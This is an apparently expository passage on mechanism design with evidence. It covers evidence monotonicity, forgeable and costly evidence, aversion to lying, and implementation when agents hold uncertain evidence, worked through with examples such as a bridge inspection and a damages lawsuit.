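With hard evidence, we can state the condition without referring to costs. Kartik and Tercieux's Proposition 2 says that f is evidence-monotonic if and only if we can choose e_i(s) from M_i(s), for every agent and state, so that whenever f(s′) differs from f(s), at least one of the following is true:

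- **Preference reversal.** For some agent i and outcome b, u_i(f(s), s) ≥ u_i(b, s) and u_i(b, s′) > u_i(f(s), s′).
- **Missing evidence.** For some agent i, e_i(s) is not in M_i(s′).
- **Refutation with a reward.** For some agent i, M_i(s′) ⊈ M_i(s), and u_i(b, s′) > u_i(f(s), s′) for some outcome b.

Here s is the state the agents falsely claim, and s′ is the true state. The first case is Maskin's and does not involve evidence. In the second, an agent cannot produce the evidence that should accompany the claim. In the third, an agent has evidence that refutes the claim, and if he presents it, the planner can give him something he prefers to f(s).

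The land example uses all three. A false claim of state 1 fails in state 2 because preferences have reversed, and in state 3 because there are no photographs. A false claim of state 3 fails in state 1 because the first developer has photographs and prefers houses to a park.

The planner needs to offer a reward only in the last case. If the evidence for a false claim is missing, the agents cannot sustain the claim even if they all like the resulting outcome. But no agent has to present evidence that refutes a claim, so he must gain from presenting it.

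In the second case, e_i(s) should be the evidence that rules out as many troublesome states as possible. If normality holds, the planner can use the agent's tightest evidence, E_i*(s).

Kartik and Tercieux illustrate this with their example of workers who can show all or part of what they have made. The employer divides a fixed sum among them according to their output, and each worker wants as much as possible. Let e_i(s) be everything worker i has made in state s. Suppose three workers have made 10, 6 and 4 units, and the employer wants to divide 100 dollars in proportion to output. The workers should then get 50, 30 and 20 dollars.

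If all three claim that the first worker made only 8 units, the shares become about 44, 33 and 22 dollars. The other two gain from this, but the first worker can show all ten units, which would be impossible if the claim were true. Under rule 2 he can then ask for any division, including one that gives him the whole 100 dollars. If all three instead claim that he made 12 units, he has to show 12 and cannot. Any false claim about output overstates or understates what someone has made, so one of these arguments always applies. Kartik and Tercieux conclude that every rule for dividing the money that never gives one worker the entire sum is evidence-monotonic.

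### When an agent already has what he wants

That last proviso matters because the employer cannot offer more to a worker who already gets everything. In the land example, ignoring state 2, suppose the council wants a reserve if rare birds nest on the land and houses otherwise. This f is measurable because the first developer has photographs in state 1 and no evidence in state 3, but the council cannot implement it without payments.

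The reason is the same as for the firm that withheld its study when the government could make no payments. If the state is 1 and everyone behaves as in state 3, only the first developer has new evidence to show, and he already gets the outcome he likes best. This behavior is therefore an equilibrium in which the council allows houses where the birds nest.

The third case of Kartik and Tercieux's Example 7 fails for this reason. Proposition 2 turns the point into a general condition. If preferences do not depend on the state and the evidence structure satisfies normality, f must have the following property for all states s and s′:

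> If, for every agent i, either M_i(s) = M_i(s′), or M_i(s) ⊆ M_i(s′) and f(s) is one of agent i's favourite outcomes in s′, then f(s) = f(s′).

This necessary condition is stronger than measurability because it also requires f(s) = f(s′) when s′ differs from s only in that some agents have extra evidence, and those agents already like f(s) best.

The two conditions coincide if f satisfies *nonsatiation*, which means that for every outcome f might prescribe, every agent would prefer some other outcome in every state. This holds whenever the planner can add small payments, because an agent would prefer the same outcome with an extra dollar. In the land example, offering a dollar for the photographs is enough to break the agreement to hide the birds, because the first developer would take the dollar and still get his houses.

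This explains why Ben-Porath and Lipman could work with measurability alone. Their main theorems allow payments, and their theorem without payments applies when the planner divides goods that every agent wants more of. In both settings the planner can always find a reward. A regulator that can only approve or reject a product may have no way to reward a firm whose product it is about to approve.

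### Evidence as part of the outcome

Ben-Porath and Lipman reconciled their results with Maskin's theorem by including the evidence that agents present in the outcome. Kartik and Tercieux make this connection exact. An *extended outcome* consists of an outcome and one piece of evidence from each agent. An extended rule prescribes f(s) in each state s, together with one or more combinations of costless evidence. Kartik and Tercieux prove in Theorem 4 that f is evidence-monotonic if and only if some extended rule is Maskin-monotonic.

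The extended rule sometimes has to allow more than one combination of outcome and evidence. Suppose there is a single agent, and f prescribes his favourite outcome, a, in all three states. He has only document x in state 1, only document y in state 2, and both in state 3. An extended rule must prescribe (a, x) in state 1 and (a, y) in state 2. In state 3, both combinations are as good as anything he could have, so neither has fallen in his ranking. Maskin monotonicity therefore requires the rule to allow both.

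We compare two planners. The ordinary planner has to let agents decide what evidence to present. The second planner receives only cheap talk, then chooses both the outcome and the evidence each agent presents. If the second planner tells an agent to present a document he does not have, the agent bears the prohibitive cost.

The second planner can implement every function the first can, because it can let each agent name his own evidence and then order him to present it. Kartik and Tercieux show that with at least three agents in an economic environment, the two planners can implement exactly the same functions.

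The reason is that each agent cares only about the outcome and his own evidence. If the second planner uses Maskin's standard mechanism, in which each agent names a complete extended outcome, it can reward a lone dissenter by changing only the outcome and the dissenter's own evidence, leaving everyone else's evidence as they announced it. The planner can therefore ask each agent to name only his own evidence and never has to choose different evidence for him, so the agents can present the evidence themselves.

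A court may still gain from the power to search an office, because a search shows it which documents exist before it decides. The second planner can give orders about evidence, but it has to choose the outcome before it learns whether an agent can obey them.

The equivalence can also fail if the environment is not economic. Suppose three agents all prefer a to b in state 1 and b to a in state 2, while the planner wants b in state 1 and a in state 2. The first agent can prove whichever state is true, but he can also stay silent, and the others have no evidence.

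The ordinary planner cannot implement this f. If messages in which the first agent stays silent lead to a, everyone gets his favourite outcome in state 1, so these messages are an equilibrium there with the wrong outcome. If they lead to b, the same is true in state 2. A planner who could choose the evidence would ask the first agent for the state and order him to prove his answer, choosing b if he says state 1 and a if he says state 2. In state 1 the agent would prefer a, but to get it he would have to prove state 2, which he cannot do, so he tells the truth. As Kartik and Tercieux note, the ordinary planner could achieve the same result if it could forbid silence.

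### When agents cannot present everything at once

Without normality, evidence can differ between every two states and still be too weak. Kartik and Tercieux show this with experts who know which of two propositions are true but have time to prove only one. Suppose the propositions are that a bridge has rust (R) and that it has cracks (C). An engineer, a contractor and the mayor all know the bridge's condition, but only the engineer has evidence, and the hearing leaves him time to prove only one defect.

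| | Neither defect | Rust only | Cracks only | Both defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer can prove | S | S, R | S, C | S, R, C |
| Authority wants to | do nothing | repaint | weld | close the bridge |

The engineer's evidence differs across all four states, so this f is measurable. Suppose the agents' preferences do not depend on the state, and all three submit their reports and evidence simultaneously. If a mechanism implemented f, it would have an equilibrium that closes the bridge when both defects are present. In that equilibrium, the engineer proves at most one defect, say rust.

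Now suppose the bridge has only rust. All three can still send the same messages, and the engineer can still present the same proof. The contractor and the mayor have the same options as before, and the engineer has fewer. Nobody could gain by changing his report when both defects were present, so nobody can gain now. The authority therefore closes a bridge that it only wanted to repaint. If the engineer proves cracks instead, the same happens to a bridge with only cracks.

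The authority must therefore treat a bridge with both defects the same way as one with only rust or one with only cracks. It can choose which, and can still treat the other three states differently from one another, provided f satisfies nonsatiation and no veto power.

To describe the problem in general, let M(s) be the set of all combinations of evidence that the agents can present together in state s, with one piece from each agent. Kartik and Tercieux call a state s *distinguishable* from a set of states T if

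> M(s) ≠ ⋃ {M(s′) : s′ is in T′} for every subset T′ of T.

If the bridge has both defects, the available evidence is exactly the evidence available with only rust combined with the evidence available with only cracks. The state "both defects" is therefore distinguishable from each of these states separately, but not from the two taken together. Whatever evidence the engineer presents, there is a state with a different prescribed outcome in which he could have presented the same evidence and had nothing to add.

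By Proposition 3, if f satisfies nonsatiation, it is evidence-monotonic if and only if every state s is distinguishable from the set T_f(s). This set contains the states that preferences alone cannot separate from s, which are the states s′ where f(s′) differs from f(s) but f(s) does not fall relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking as the state changes from s to s′.

If every state is distinguishable from the set of all other states and there are at least three agents, the planner can implement every f that satisfies nonsatiation and no veto power, whatever the agents' preferences. Kartik and Tercieux say that if even one state is not distinguishable in this way, there are some preferences and some f satisfying both conditions that the planner cannot implement.

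Under normality, separating states in pairs is equivalent to separating one state from a set. Suppose M(s) is the union of M(s′) over several states s′. If all agents can present their tightest evidence in s, that combination must also be available in one of these states, say s″. The agents then have all the evidence in s″ that they have in s, and no more, because M(s″) is part of the union. So M(s) = M(s″), and the evidence does not differ between the two states.

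Several agents with limited time can sometimes prove together what none of them could prove alone. In another of Kartik and Tercieux's examples, there are two agents with evidence, and each can present only one document:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 has | x or y | x | y |
| Agent 2 has | x or y | y | x |

Any document that either agent can present in state 1 also exists in state 2 or state 3. But if both agents present x, the state must be 1, because in each of the other states one of them lacks it. So state 1 is distinguishable from the other two states together.

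The same reasoning shows that Kartik and Tercieux claim too much in their example of the two propositions. They conclude that the planner cannot give "both true" its own outcome even with three or more experts who can all prove either proposition, but this does not follow from their definition. If two engineers can each prove one defect, one can prove rust and the other cracks, and this combination is available only if the bridge has both. The negative result holds when only one expert has the evidence.

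### Asking again, or asking later

An authority that can hold a second hearing has a simpler solution. The engineer needs only two hearings to prove that the bridge has both defects, presenting proof of rust at one and proof of cracks at the next. Ben-Porath and Lipman observe that normality is effectively restored if each agent has enough rounds to present documents that together prove everything he can prove.

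More rounds help only if the limit applies to each round separately. If the engineer has a fixed number of hours for the whole case, or if the test for rust destroys the sample he needs to test for cracks, he can still prove only one defect.

Kartik and Tercieux say that multi-stage mechanisms would not change their results about Nash equilibrium, but they exclude mechanisms that indirectly change what agents can prove. Repeated rounds of evidence and random choice of which document to request both have this effect. For example, if the engineer claims that both defects exist and the authority then tosses a coin to decide which one he must prove, he is certain to succeed only if the claim is true.

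A planner using subgame-perfect equilibrium needs only one document and no coin toss, because in Ben-Porath and Lipman's sequential mechanism the challenge determines which document the engineer needs. If the bridge has rust and he either hides cracks or invents them, the authority asks him to prove cracks. When everyone submits evidence at the same time, he has to choose his document before he knows which claim it must settle.

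Banerjee and colleagues show that if each agent can submit two pieces of evidence, distinguishability is also sufficient for implementation by a simultaneous mechanism with two or more agents. The mechanism does not use an integer game, and the result allows for mixed strategies. For the engineer, submitting two pieces of evidence would itself remove the problem.

Such a time limit is an extreme form of cost, since the first document is free and the second is impossible to provide. More often, each additional document has a moderate cost, and so does a false one.

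## Evidence that is costly or can be forged

An engineer who works late to prove a second defect pays for true evidence, and a plaintiff who buys a fake X-ray pays for false evidence. Kartik and Tercieux's cost function c_i(E, s), the cost to agent i of presenting evidence E in state s, covers both. It also puts different kinds of message on a single scale:

| Message | Cost if true | Cost if false |
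|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0 | 0 |
| Statement by someone who dislikes lying | 0 | small |
| Document that someone could forge | 0 | δ |
| Hard evidence | 0 | more than any change of outcome is worth |
| Hard evidence that takes effort to present | moderate | more than any change of outcome is worth |

### Why a small forging cost is enough

A judge who awards 100,000 dollars to anyone with an X-ray of a broken spine, and 10,000 dollars to everyone else, can rely on X-rays only if a fake costs more than 90,000 dollars. Ben-Porath and Lipman show that better rules work even when faking evidence costs much less. Let M_i(s) now mean the evidence that agent i can present for free in state s, and suppose that the agent can also present evidence outside M_i(s), but only at a cost δ. Their mechanisms still implement every measurable f for any positive δ, as long as the planner sets the reward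 for evidence, ε, below δ.

In the sequential game between the firm and the environmental group, the stakes are 10, the fine F is 12 and ε is 1. Let a fake study cost the firm δ = 2. If the threat is low and the group challenges the firm's claim, the firm has no real study and must choose between two losses:

> show nothing and lose F + ε = 13, or forge the study and lose F + δ = 14.

The firm shows nothing, just as it did when it could not forge. The group can predict this, so it still challenges every false claim and no true ones, and the firm still tells the truth.

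The stakes do not affect this comparison because the firm's claim has already determined the project and the challenge has already cost the firm 12. The firm can now gain only ε by forging. The judge could use the same rules with a fine of 100,000 dollars and a reward of one dollar. If a plaintiff with a bruise claimed a broken spine and the defendant challenged him, forging evidence would cost him two dollars and save him only one. He would not forge it, and the defendant would collect 100,000 dollars, so the plaintiff would have no reason to lie in the first place. A forging cost of two dollars is then enough to protect a decision worth 90,000.

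The simultaneous mechanism with Carla, Dan and Eva also works when evidence can be forged, for a slightly different reason. If all three truthfully report that nobody found a coin, Carla could refute the report with a fake, but she would pay δ to earn ε, which is a loss if ε < δ. If all three falsely report that Carla found one, she must have attached a fake. This is not an equilibrium, because she could save δ by leaving the fake out, and the dig would still continue at her site since the other two agree. Any positive δ rules out this false equilibrium, so the planner needs ε < δ only to preserve the truthful one.

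The direct mechanism of Banerjee and colleagues is more vulnerable because it pays much more for a refutation. In the two-agent version, it pays 5, while any change of project is worth less than 1. If the threat is low and both agents say so, the firm can use a fake study to refute the group's true claim and collect 5. Truth-telling is then an equilibrium only if a fake costs at least five times the stakes.

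Their lottery version, which needs three agents, largely removes this problem by multiplying the direct mechanism's payments by a small probability p. An agent can gain at most 14 and lose at most 20 in those payments, so with p = 0.0001 his choice of evidence affects his payoff by at most 0.0034. Forgery is unprofitable if it costs more than 0.34% of the stakes, and the planner can lower this threshold by reducing p.

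### Choosing the reward

The planner needs to know a lower bound on δ, but not its exact value. Suppose a fake study costs 2, but the government overestimates this cost and sets ε at 3. After a challenge, a firm without a study now forges one, because this costs 14 in total and showing nothing costs 15. The firm therefore presents a study after every challenge, whatever the threat. The group wins every challenge to a claim of "low" and loses every challenge to a claim of "medium". If the threat is low, an honest firm gets the full project, worth 10, but loses 14. By saying "medium", it would get the smaller project and pay nothing. The firm therefore always says "medium", and the government never allows the full project.

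At δ = 0, any positive reward makes faking worthwhile, so the study is cheap talk. The planner can implement every f that the evidence allows if a fake costs one cent, but the evidence is useless if a fake costs nothing. This jump depends on the theorem's assumption that agents respond to even a fraction of a cent.

Real agents might make these mistakes, and a small δ limits how strongly the planner can deter them. After a challenge, a firm that has a study loses ε if it fails to show it, and a firm that has none loses δ − ε if it forges one. Raising ε increases the first loss but reduces the second, so the planner can't raise the smaller of the two above δ/2. With δ = 2 and ε = 1, the firm loses only 1 from either mistake, so a careless or spiteful firm can still defeat the mechanism. The theorem doesn't depend on the size of δ, but the result is less reliable in practice when δ is small.

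Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, provide some evidence on how weak small incentives can be. In their experiment with 159 participants, each worker in a pair was privately either a beginner or an expert and sent a message about this. A passive third participant earned more when the messages were accurate. A beginner lost nothing by posing as an expert, and two workers who both did so could earn more at the third participant's expense. When the messages had neutral labels such as "Option A", both workers sent the message meaning "expert" in 61% of cases.

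The researchers then added a third option, equivalent to leaving the question blank. If the other worker chose this option, posing as an expert became worse for a beginner. Few workers chose it, so posing cost only about five cents on average, compared with average earnings of $3.69. The bad equilibrium became 11 percentage points less common, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Brown and colleagues point out that this need not be irrational, because a worker who expects the other not to choose the third option loses nothing by posing. Still, the result suggests that a few cents may not be enough to break an agreement that benefits everyone in it.

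Changing the wording had a much larger effect. When a beginner had to type "I am an expert" to lie, the bad equilibrium became 38 to 39 percentage points less common. In the version without the third option, the share of beginners who told the truth rose from 20% to 65%. The money at stake was the same, so many participants were averse to the lie itself.

### A dislike of lying as evidence

If lying has a cost, a bare statement can work like a document that is expensive to forge. Kartik and Tercieux model this by letting the agent's "evidence" be a statement that names a state. Naming the true state is free, and naming any other costs δ, which can be as small as we like:

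> c_i("s", s) = 0, and c_i("s′", s) = δ for every s′ other than s.

In each state, the only costless evidence is the true statement, so e_i(s) must be "s". Suppose everyone names s when the true state is s′. Each agent would rather get the same outcome f(s) while saying "s′", because this saves him δ. If the true state were s, saying "s′" would instead cost him δ. His preference between these two combinations of outcome and statement therefore reverses for every pair of states, so every f is evidence-monotonic, even if no agent's ranking of outcomes changes with the state.

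It follows (Corollary 1) that if there are at least three agents, the environment is economic, and in every state at least one agent has this dislike of lying, the planner can fully implement every f in Nash equilibrium. The planner doesn't have to know who the honest agent is. Hitoshi Matsushima (2008) was the first to study implementation with a dislike of lying, and Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen (2012) proved a slightly stronger version of the corollary with a very simple mechanism.

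If the others agree on a lie, the rules allow the honest agent to tell the truth and ask for the outcome that the lie would have produced. He avoids lying without giving up anything he wants, which is enough to break the agreement. The theorem therefore needs only one person with a very mild scruple, and the experiment suggests that many people have stronger ones. Brown and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of ninety papers, covering about forty thousand participants, in which people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. But an agent who feels no discomfort about a particular lie has δ = 0, and his statement is cheap talk again.

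Ben-Porath and Lipman observe that the honesty results amount to assuming that in every state someone can prove exactly what the state is, with evidence that others could forge at a small cost. Measurability is a much weaker assumption, since it allows evidence to be partial and to differ among agents. Ben-Porath and Lipman's forgery result therefore generalises the honesty results for settings with payments.

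### When the truth is costly too

Unlike honest statements, many useful signals are costly even when genuine. Kartik and Tercieux use the example of education, which Michael Spence made famous as a signal of ability. An employer has one job and wants to give it to the most able worker at a wage equal to what that worker produces. The workers know each other's abilities. Education doesn't increase their output, but it is less costly for more able workers.

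Suppose a worker of ability a incurs a cost of e/a to get e units of education. Worker 1 has ability 5 in state s and 2 in state s′, while worker 2 has ability 3 in both. The employer wants to hire worker 1 at a wage of 5 in state s and worker 2 at a wage of 3 in state s′. In either state, the least costly level of education is zero, so e_i(s) and e_i(s′) are both zero.

Now suppose the state is s′ and both workers behave as in s, with no education. Worker 1 gets the job at a wage of 5. Worker 2 would like the job, but education costs him the same in both states, so any offer he would prefer now he would also have preferred in s. Education costs worker 1 more in s′ than in s, so he has no new reason to ask for anything else. Neither worker therefore has a reason to challenge the false claim that the state is s, so f is not evidence-monotonic and the employer cannot implement it in Nash equilibrium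 if workers must not waste money on education. As with the piano, the difficulty is that a worker can use education to show that he is more able than people say, but not that he is less able.

An employer who accepts some waste can do better by offering worker 1 the job only if he completes slightly more than ten units of education, and otherwise hiring worker 2. The education would cost worker 1 more than the wage if his ability is 2, but only about 2 if his ability is 5. The employer then always hires the right worker at the right wage, but in state s worker 1 spends about 40% of his wage on useless education.

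A sequential game can avoid this waste, because Kartik and Tercieux's negative result applies only to Nash equilibrium. Suppose worker 1 claims to have ability 5 and worker 2 challenges him. The employer fines worker 1 as in the evidence game, then offers him 0.3 to complete one unit of education. The education would cost him 0.2 if his claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, so he accepts only if it is true. His choice determines whether worker 2 wins or loses the challenge. In subgame-perfect equilibrium, worker 1 tells the truth, worker 2 does not challenge him, and nobody studies. In general, the reward must be between the cost of genuine evidence and the higher cost of a fake. If the two costs are close, the planner has to know both quite precisely.

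### Covering the cost of true evidence

Banerjee and colleagues study implementation in a single simultaneous round when true evidence is costly to present and agents cannot forge it. In their Theorem 3, the agents know all the costs, but the planner knows only an upper bound, C. A direct mechanism can implement f in Nash equilibrium for every such cost structure if and only if f is measurable. Like their original theorem, this result requires normality and covers mixed strategies.

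The mechanism uses the same four payments as before, but they must be larger, and the proof must change. A firm that must pay to present its study won't do so when there is only a tiny chance that the group will say "low", so the group might occasionally lie without being punished.

Suppose the threat is medium and presenting the study can cost the firm as much as the stakes, so C = 1. The planner can set the refutation payment at 11, the support fine at 2, the disagreement fine at 1, and the disclosure fine at 2.1 for each state that an agent's evidence leaves open. The argument then has three steps:

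1. **The group says "low" less than half the time.** If it said "low" more often, the firm would expect to earn at least 5.5 by refuting it and would always attach the study. The group would then lose 11 with every such lie. Telling the truth instead could cost it at most 10.3 in other fines and changes of outcome.
2. **The firm always attaches its study.** At least half the time, the group says "medium" or "high", and both claims need the study to support them. Hiding it would then add at least 2.1 to the firm's disclosure fine, or at least 1.05 on average, which is more than the study costs to present.
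3. **The group never says "low".** The study is now always on the table and would refute this claim every time.

The other lies then fail as they did when evidence was free. But the firm has to present its study, and bear the cost, every time the threat is medium. In the sequential game, nobody presents evidence in equilibrium.

Theorem 4 covers planners who know the full cost function and want agents to present only their cheapest evidence in equilibrium. A direct mechanism for two or more agents can then implement f in pure strategies, for all preferences within the known bound, if and only if f is evidence-monotonic when rankings of outcomes stay fixed. Agent i can challenge a claim of s in state s′ if some evidence E becomes cheaper, relative to the evidence e_i(s) that goes with the claim, when the state changes from s to s′:

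> c_i(E, s′) − c_i(e_i(s), s′) < c_i(E, s) − c_i(e_i(s), s).

The planner offers a payment for switching to E that lies between these two differences, so switching is profitable in s′ but not in s. Suppose a real study is free and a fake costs 0.6. If the agents claim a low threat, the planner offers the firm 0.3 for a study. The firm gains 0.3 by accepting if the threat is medium and loses 0.3 if it is low. If the agents claim a medium threat, the planner lets the firm pay 0.3 to withdraw the study, which is worthwhile only if the study is fake. Unlike hard evidence, a study that can be faked doesn't prove the threat level by itself, but the firm's response to the offer does.

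Neither theorem includes the other. If agents dislike lying, every f is evidence-monotonic, but they can make every statement in every state, so only constant functions are measurable and Theorem 3 does not help. Banerjee and colleagues also give an example of the opposite case, which can be applied to the bridge that may have rust, cracks or both. Suppose the engineer can prove either defect for free but must pay for a longer report to prove both together. His evidence differs in all four states, so by Theorem 3 the authority can implement any f, with the engineer paying for the longer report whenever the bridge has both defects. Theorem 4 rules out such spending, so a bridge with one defect can again pass for one with both. Kartik and Tercieux had asked which functions a planner could implement if it accepted costly evidence in equilibrium, and Banerjee and colleagues describe Theorem 3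 as a step towards an answer.

### When nobody else knows the truth

All of these mechanisms rely on agents who know the state and can expose each other's lies. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) studies a planner who has no such agents. The planner has a few identical items to give away, such as contracts, research grants or public housing. Each applicant knows only his own merit and sends a signal of it. He can understate his merit for free, but exaggerating it by x costs him ηx. An item is worth 1 to him, so with η = 2 he would exaggerate by up to 0.5 to be sure of getting one. The planner also cannot use payments, since the resource may itself be money.

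The stakes matter again here because the signal has to determine who gets the item. The planner wants to choose deserving applicants but also cares about applicants' welfare, which exaggeration reduces. Li and Qiu find that the best rule divides applicants into ranges of merit. In some ranges, the planner can rank applicants without tempting anyone to exaggerate. In the others, it either uses a lottery that removes all reason to exaggerate, or gives the item to the applicant with the highest signal and accepts the welfare lost to exaggeration. A compromise that leads to a little exaggeration is never optimal. If a large share of applicants can receive an item, as in college admissions, the lottery applies to those near the cutoff.

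This result concerns partial implementation, since the planner chooses the best equilibrium. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) likewise shows that a form of the revelation principle holds when misreporting is costly. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) studies which rules for dividing a bankrupt estate lead creditors to report truthfully when supporting a claim is costly.

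## Evidence that an agent may or may not have

In all the mechanisms for hard evidence so far, agents who know the state also know what each of them can prove. The environmental group challenges the firm's claim of a low threat because it is sure the firm has a study. But in many disputes, people know what happened but not what proof of it survives. A defendant who saw an accident knows how bad it was, but may not know whether the plaintiff kept any records.

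Banerjee and Chen study this case in *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* (2022, revised August 2025). The agents still know the state and the planner still does not, but each agent's evidence is now a random draw that only he sees. Everyone, including the planner, knows how the probabilities depend on the state. The planner wants every equilibrium to produce the outcome f(s), without transfers, whatever evidence the agents turn out to have.

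### A document that may not exist

Their main example is a lawsuit in which the damage is low, medium or high. Suppose the judge wants to award $10,000, $50,000 or $100,000 respectively. The plaintiff may have a document that rules out low damage, and the defendant never has any evidence.

| Plaintiff's evidence | Low damage | Medium damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
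| Document that proves {medium, high} | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The document could be a log from the machine that caused the injury. The log can exist under both medium and high damage, so it refutes neither. But a worse accident is more likely to destroy it, so it is more likely to exist under medium damage, and both parties know this.

The judge sees only one trial, so she cannot measure how often the log appears, but she could ask the defendant to bet on it. Suppose the plaintiff always shows the log when he has it. An even bet of one dollar that the log will appear then gains the defendant 20 cents on average if damage is medium and loses 20 cents on average if damage is high. The judge could therefore infer the level of damage from whether the defendant is willing to bet.

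The plaintiff can defeat this by hiding the log some of the time. If the damage is medium and he shows the log in two out of three cases in which he has it, the probability that it appears is

> 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.4,

exactly as it would be under high damage. The defendant would now lose 20 cents on average by betting that the log will appear, so he has no reason to bet.

This creates an equilibrium with the wrong award under any rules that work when the damage is high. Under such rules, the high-damage equilibrium awards 100,000 dollars with no other payments, whether or not the plaintiff has the log. Suppose the damage is medium, the plaintiff hides the log one time in three, and both parties otherwise behave as they would under high damage. The defendant faces the same chances as under high damage, so his best reply is the same. A plaintiff with the log also has the same options as he would under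 high damage, none of which is worth more than 100,000 dollars. He gets that amount whether he shows or hides the log, so he is willing to choose at random.

The judge must therefore make the same award for medium and high damage, even though the evidence is distributed differently in the two cases. Imitation is possible in only one direction, because under high damage the plaintiff has the log only 40% of the time and cannot show it often enough to imitate medium damage. But imitation in one direction is enough to prevent full implementation.

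### A rare document that settles the matter

Now suppose that, when damage is high, the plaintiff also has a 1% chance of having a scan that proves it. The probabilities under high damage become 0.59 for no evidence, 0.40 for the log alone and 0.01 for the scan. Under medium damage, the plaintiff can hide the log to show it less often, but he never has the scan, so he can no longer imitate high damage exactly.

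The scan is useful to the judge even though it is missing from 99% of high-damage cases. If the damage is medium, the defendant knows that the scan cannot appear and can safely bet against it, but the same bet is risky if the damage is high.

A rare document that exists only under medium damage would also help, for a different reason. The plaintiff could still hide it and imitate high damage, but the document would refute a claim of high damage. If the judge offered a small reward for refuting that claim, a plaintiff who had the document would no longer be willing to hide it.

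### No Perfect Deceptions

A *perfect deception* is a way of withholding evidence that makes one state look exactly like another, when nobody can have evidence that refutes the false state. To write this down, assume normality, and assume that the agents' draws are independent, given the state. Let p_i(E | s) be the probability that E is agent i's tightest evidence in state s, and let h_i(E′ | E) be the probability that he presents E′ when he has E. He can only present evidence he has. The agents have a perfect deception from the true state s to a false state c if, for every agent i:

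> 1. Agent i never has evidence in s that refutes c.
> 2. For some h_i, Σ_E p_i(E | s) h_i(E′ | E) = p_i(E′ | c) for every E′.

The first part matters in the trial when the damage is medium and the parties want to claim it is low. The plaintiff can make the damage look low by always hiding the log. But 60% of the time he has a log that refutes the claim, and the judge can pay him to show it.

The condition *No Perfect Deceptions*, or NPD, requires that

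> if the agents have a perfect deception from s to c, then f(s) = f(c).

If evidence is certain, NPD is the same as measurability. The first part of the definition of a perfect deception then requires that no agent have more evidence in s than in c, and the second part requires that no agent have less. So a perfect deception is possible only when every agent has the same evidence in both states.

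Banerjee and Chen show in Theorem 1 that a planner can implement f in Bayes–Nash equilibrium, including mixed strategies, if and only if f satisfies NPD. Their mechanism works for two or more agents and does not use an integer or modulo game. It also has *limited liability*, meaning that no agent ever has to pay more than a fixed amount.

The argument about the trial proves that NPD is necessary when preferences do not depend on the state. Suppose a mechanism implements f, and fix an equilibrium for state c. Suppose also that the true state is s, but each agent withholds evidence according to h_i and then behaves as an agent with the remaining evidence would in c. The other agents cannot distinguish this from c, so their best replies are the same. No agent can have evidence that would be impossible in c, so no agent has an option that was unavailable there. In c every agent gets f(c) without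 transfers, whatever evidence he has, so withholding does not make him worse off. This behavior is therefore an equilibrium in s with outcome f(c), which is wrong unless f(s) = f(c).

### Testing for a perfect deception

Lemma 1 of the paper reduces the second part of the definition to a test of *stochastic dominance*, so we do not have to search through every way of withholding evidence. Because an agent can withhold evidence but cannot create it, he can imitate c only if he tends to have at least as much evidence in s as in c.

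When an agent's possible evidence runs from weakest to strongest, we compare the probability of having at least each amount. In the trial with the scan, this gives:

| Plaintiff has at least | Medium damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|
| the log | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| the scan | 0 | 0.01 |

The plaintiff can imitate high damage under medium damage only if the medium column is at least as large as the high column in both rows. It is larger in the first row but smaller in the second, so the plaintiff cannot imitate high damage. Without the scan, only the first row remains, and the plaintiff can.

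Some evidence has no such order. Suppose an agent may have a letter, a photograph, both or neither:

| State | Both | Letter only | Photograph only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The agent is more likely to have the letter in s (60%) than in c (50%), and the same is true of the photograph. He is also more likely to have both in s. But he has at least one of them only 60% of the time in s, compared with 90% in c, so in s he would too often have nothing to show.

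The general test therefore uses *upper sets*. A set U of possible evidence holdings is an upper set if an agent whose holding is in U would still be in U if he had more evidence. "At least one of the two documents" is an example. Agent i can imitate c in state s if and only if, for every upper set U,

> the probability that his evidence is in U is at least as large in s as in c.

This test is necessary because withholding evidence can never move an agent into an upper set. It is also sufficient, though this is harder to prove. If every upper set passes, some way of withholding evidence produces exactly the right probabilities.

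### Why the limit depends on randomising and on who gets paid

The plaintiff in the original trial has to randomise to make the log appear with probability 0.4, because it appears with probability 0.6 if he always shows it and never appears if he always hides it. The first version of *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* shows that a planner who worries only about pure-strategy equilibria needs a weaker condition, No Pure-Perfect Deceptions, and the original trial satisfies it.

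The judge would be unwise to rely on this. The plaintiff does not need to toss a coin, because he could base his decision to show the log on an irrelevant fact that only he knows, such as which of three equally likely errands he was running when he found it. To everyone else, this would look the same as randomising.

A perfect deception makes it impossible for a mechanism to tell the states apart if the mechanism makes no payments in equilibrium and the planner requires every Bayes–Nash equilibrium to give the right outcome. Banerjee and Chen say this is true of any mechanism, but relaxing either requirement can help.

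Suppose the judge always pays the plaintiff a dollar for the log, and the award depends only on what the defendant says. The plaintiff then shows the log whenever he has it. A defendant who says "medium" must bet B dollars, at even odds, that the plaintiff will show the log. If damage is high, saying "medium" would save the defendant 50,000 dollars on the award but lose him 0.2B on average, so he tells the truth if B is more than 250,000. If damage is medium, he is willing to take the bet. This separates medium from high damage, but a defendant who honestly says "medium" in a case worth 50,000 dollars wins or loses over 250,000 depending on whether a log survived.

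A sequential game can avoid payments in equilibrium if there is also a witness who knows the damage. Leaving low damage aside, the judge could use these rules:

1. The defendant claims that the damage is medium or high, and this determines the award.
2. The witness accepts or challenges the claim.
3. After a challenge, the defendant pays a large fine and must bet a dollar, at even odds, for or against the log appearing.
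4. The plaintiff receives a dollar if he shows the log.

A witness who challenges the defendant's claim wins a large sum if the defendant's bet contradicts that claim, and loses the same sum if the bet fits it. At the last step, a plaintiff who has the log shows it. The defendant therefore bets that the log will be shown when the damage is medium, and that it won't be when the damage is high, which gains him 20 cents on average in both cases. The witness can foresee this and challenges only false claims, so the defendant tells the truth and nobody pays anything.

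The perfect deception fails here because the plaintiff decides whether to hide the log only after a challenge, when hiding it would cost him a dollar. But the rules rely on subgame-perfect equilibrium, which makes them fragile, and a mere 20 cents determines who receives a large fine.

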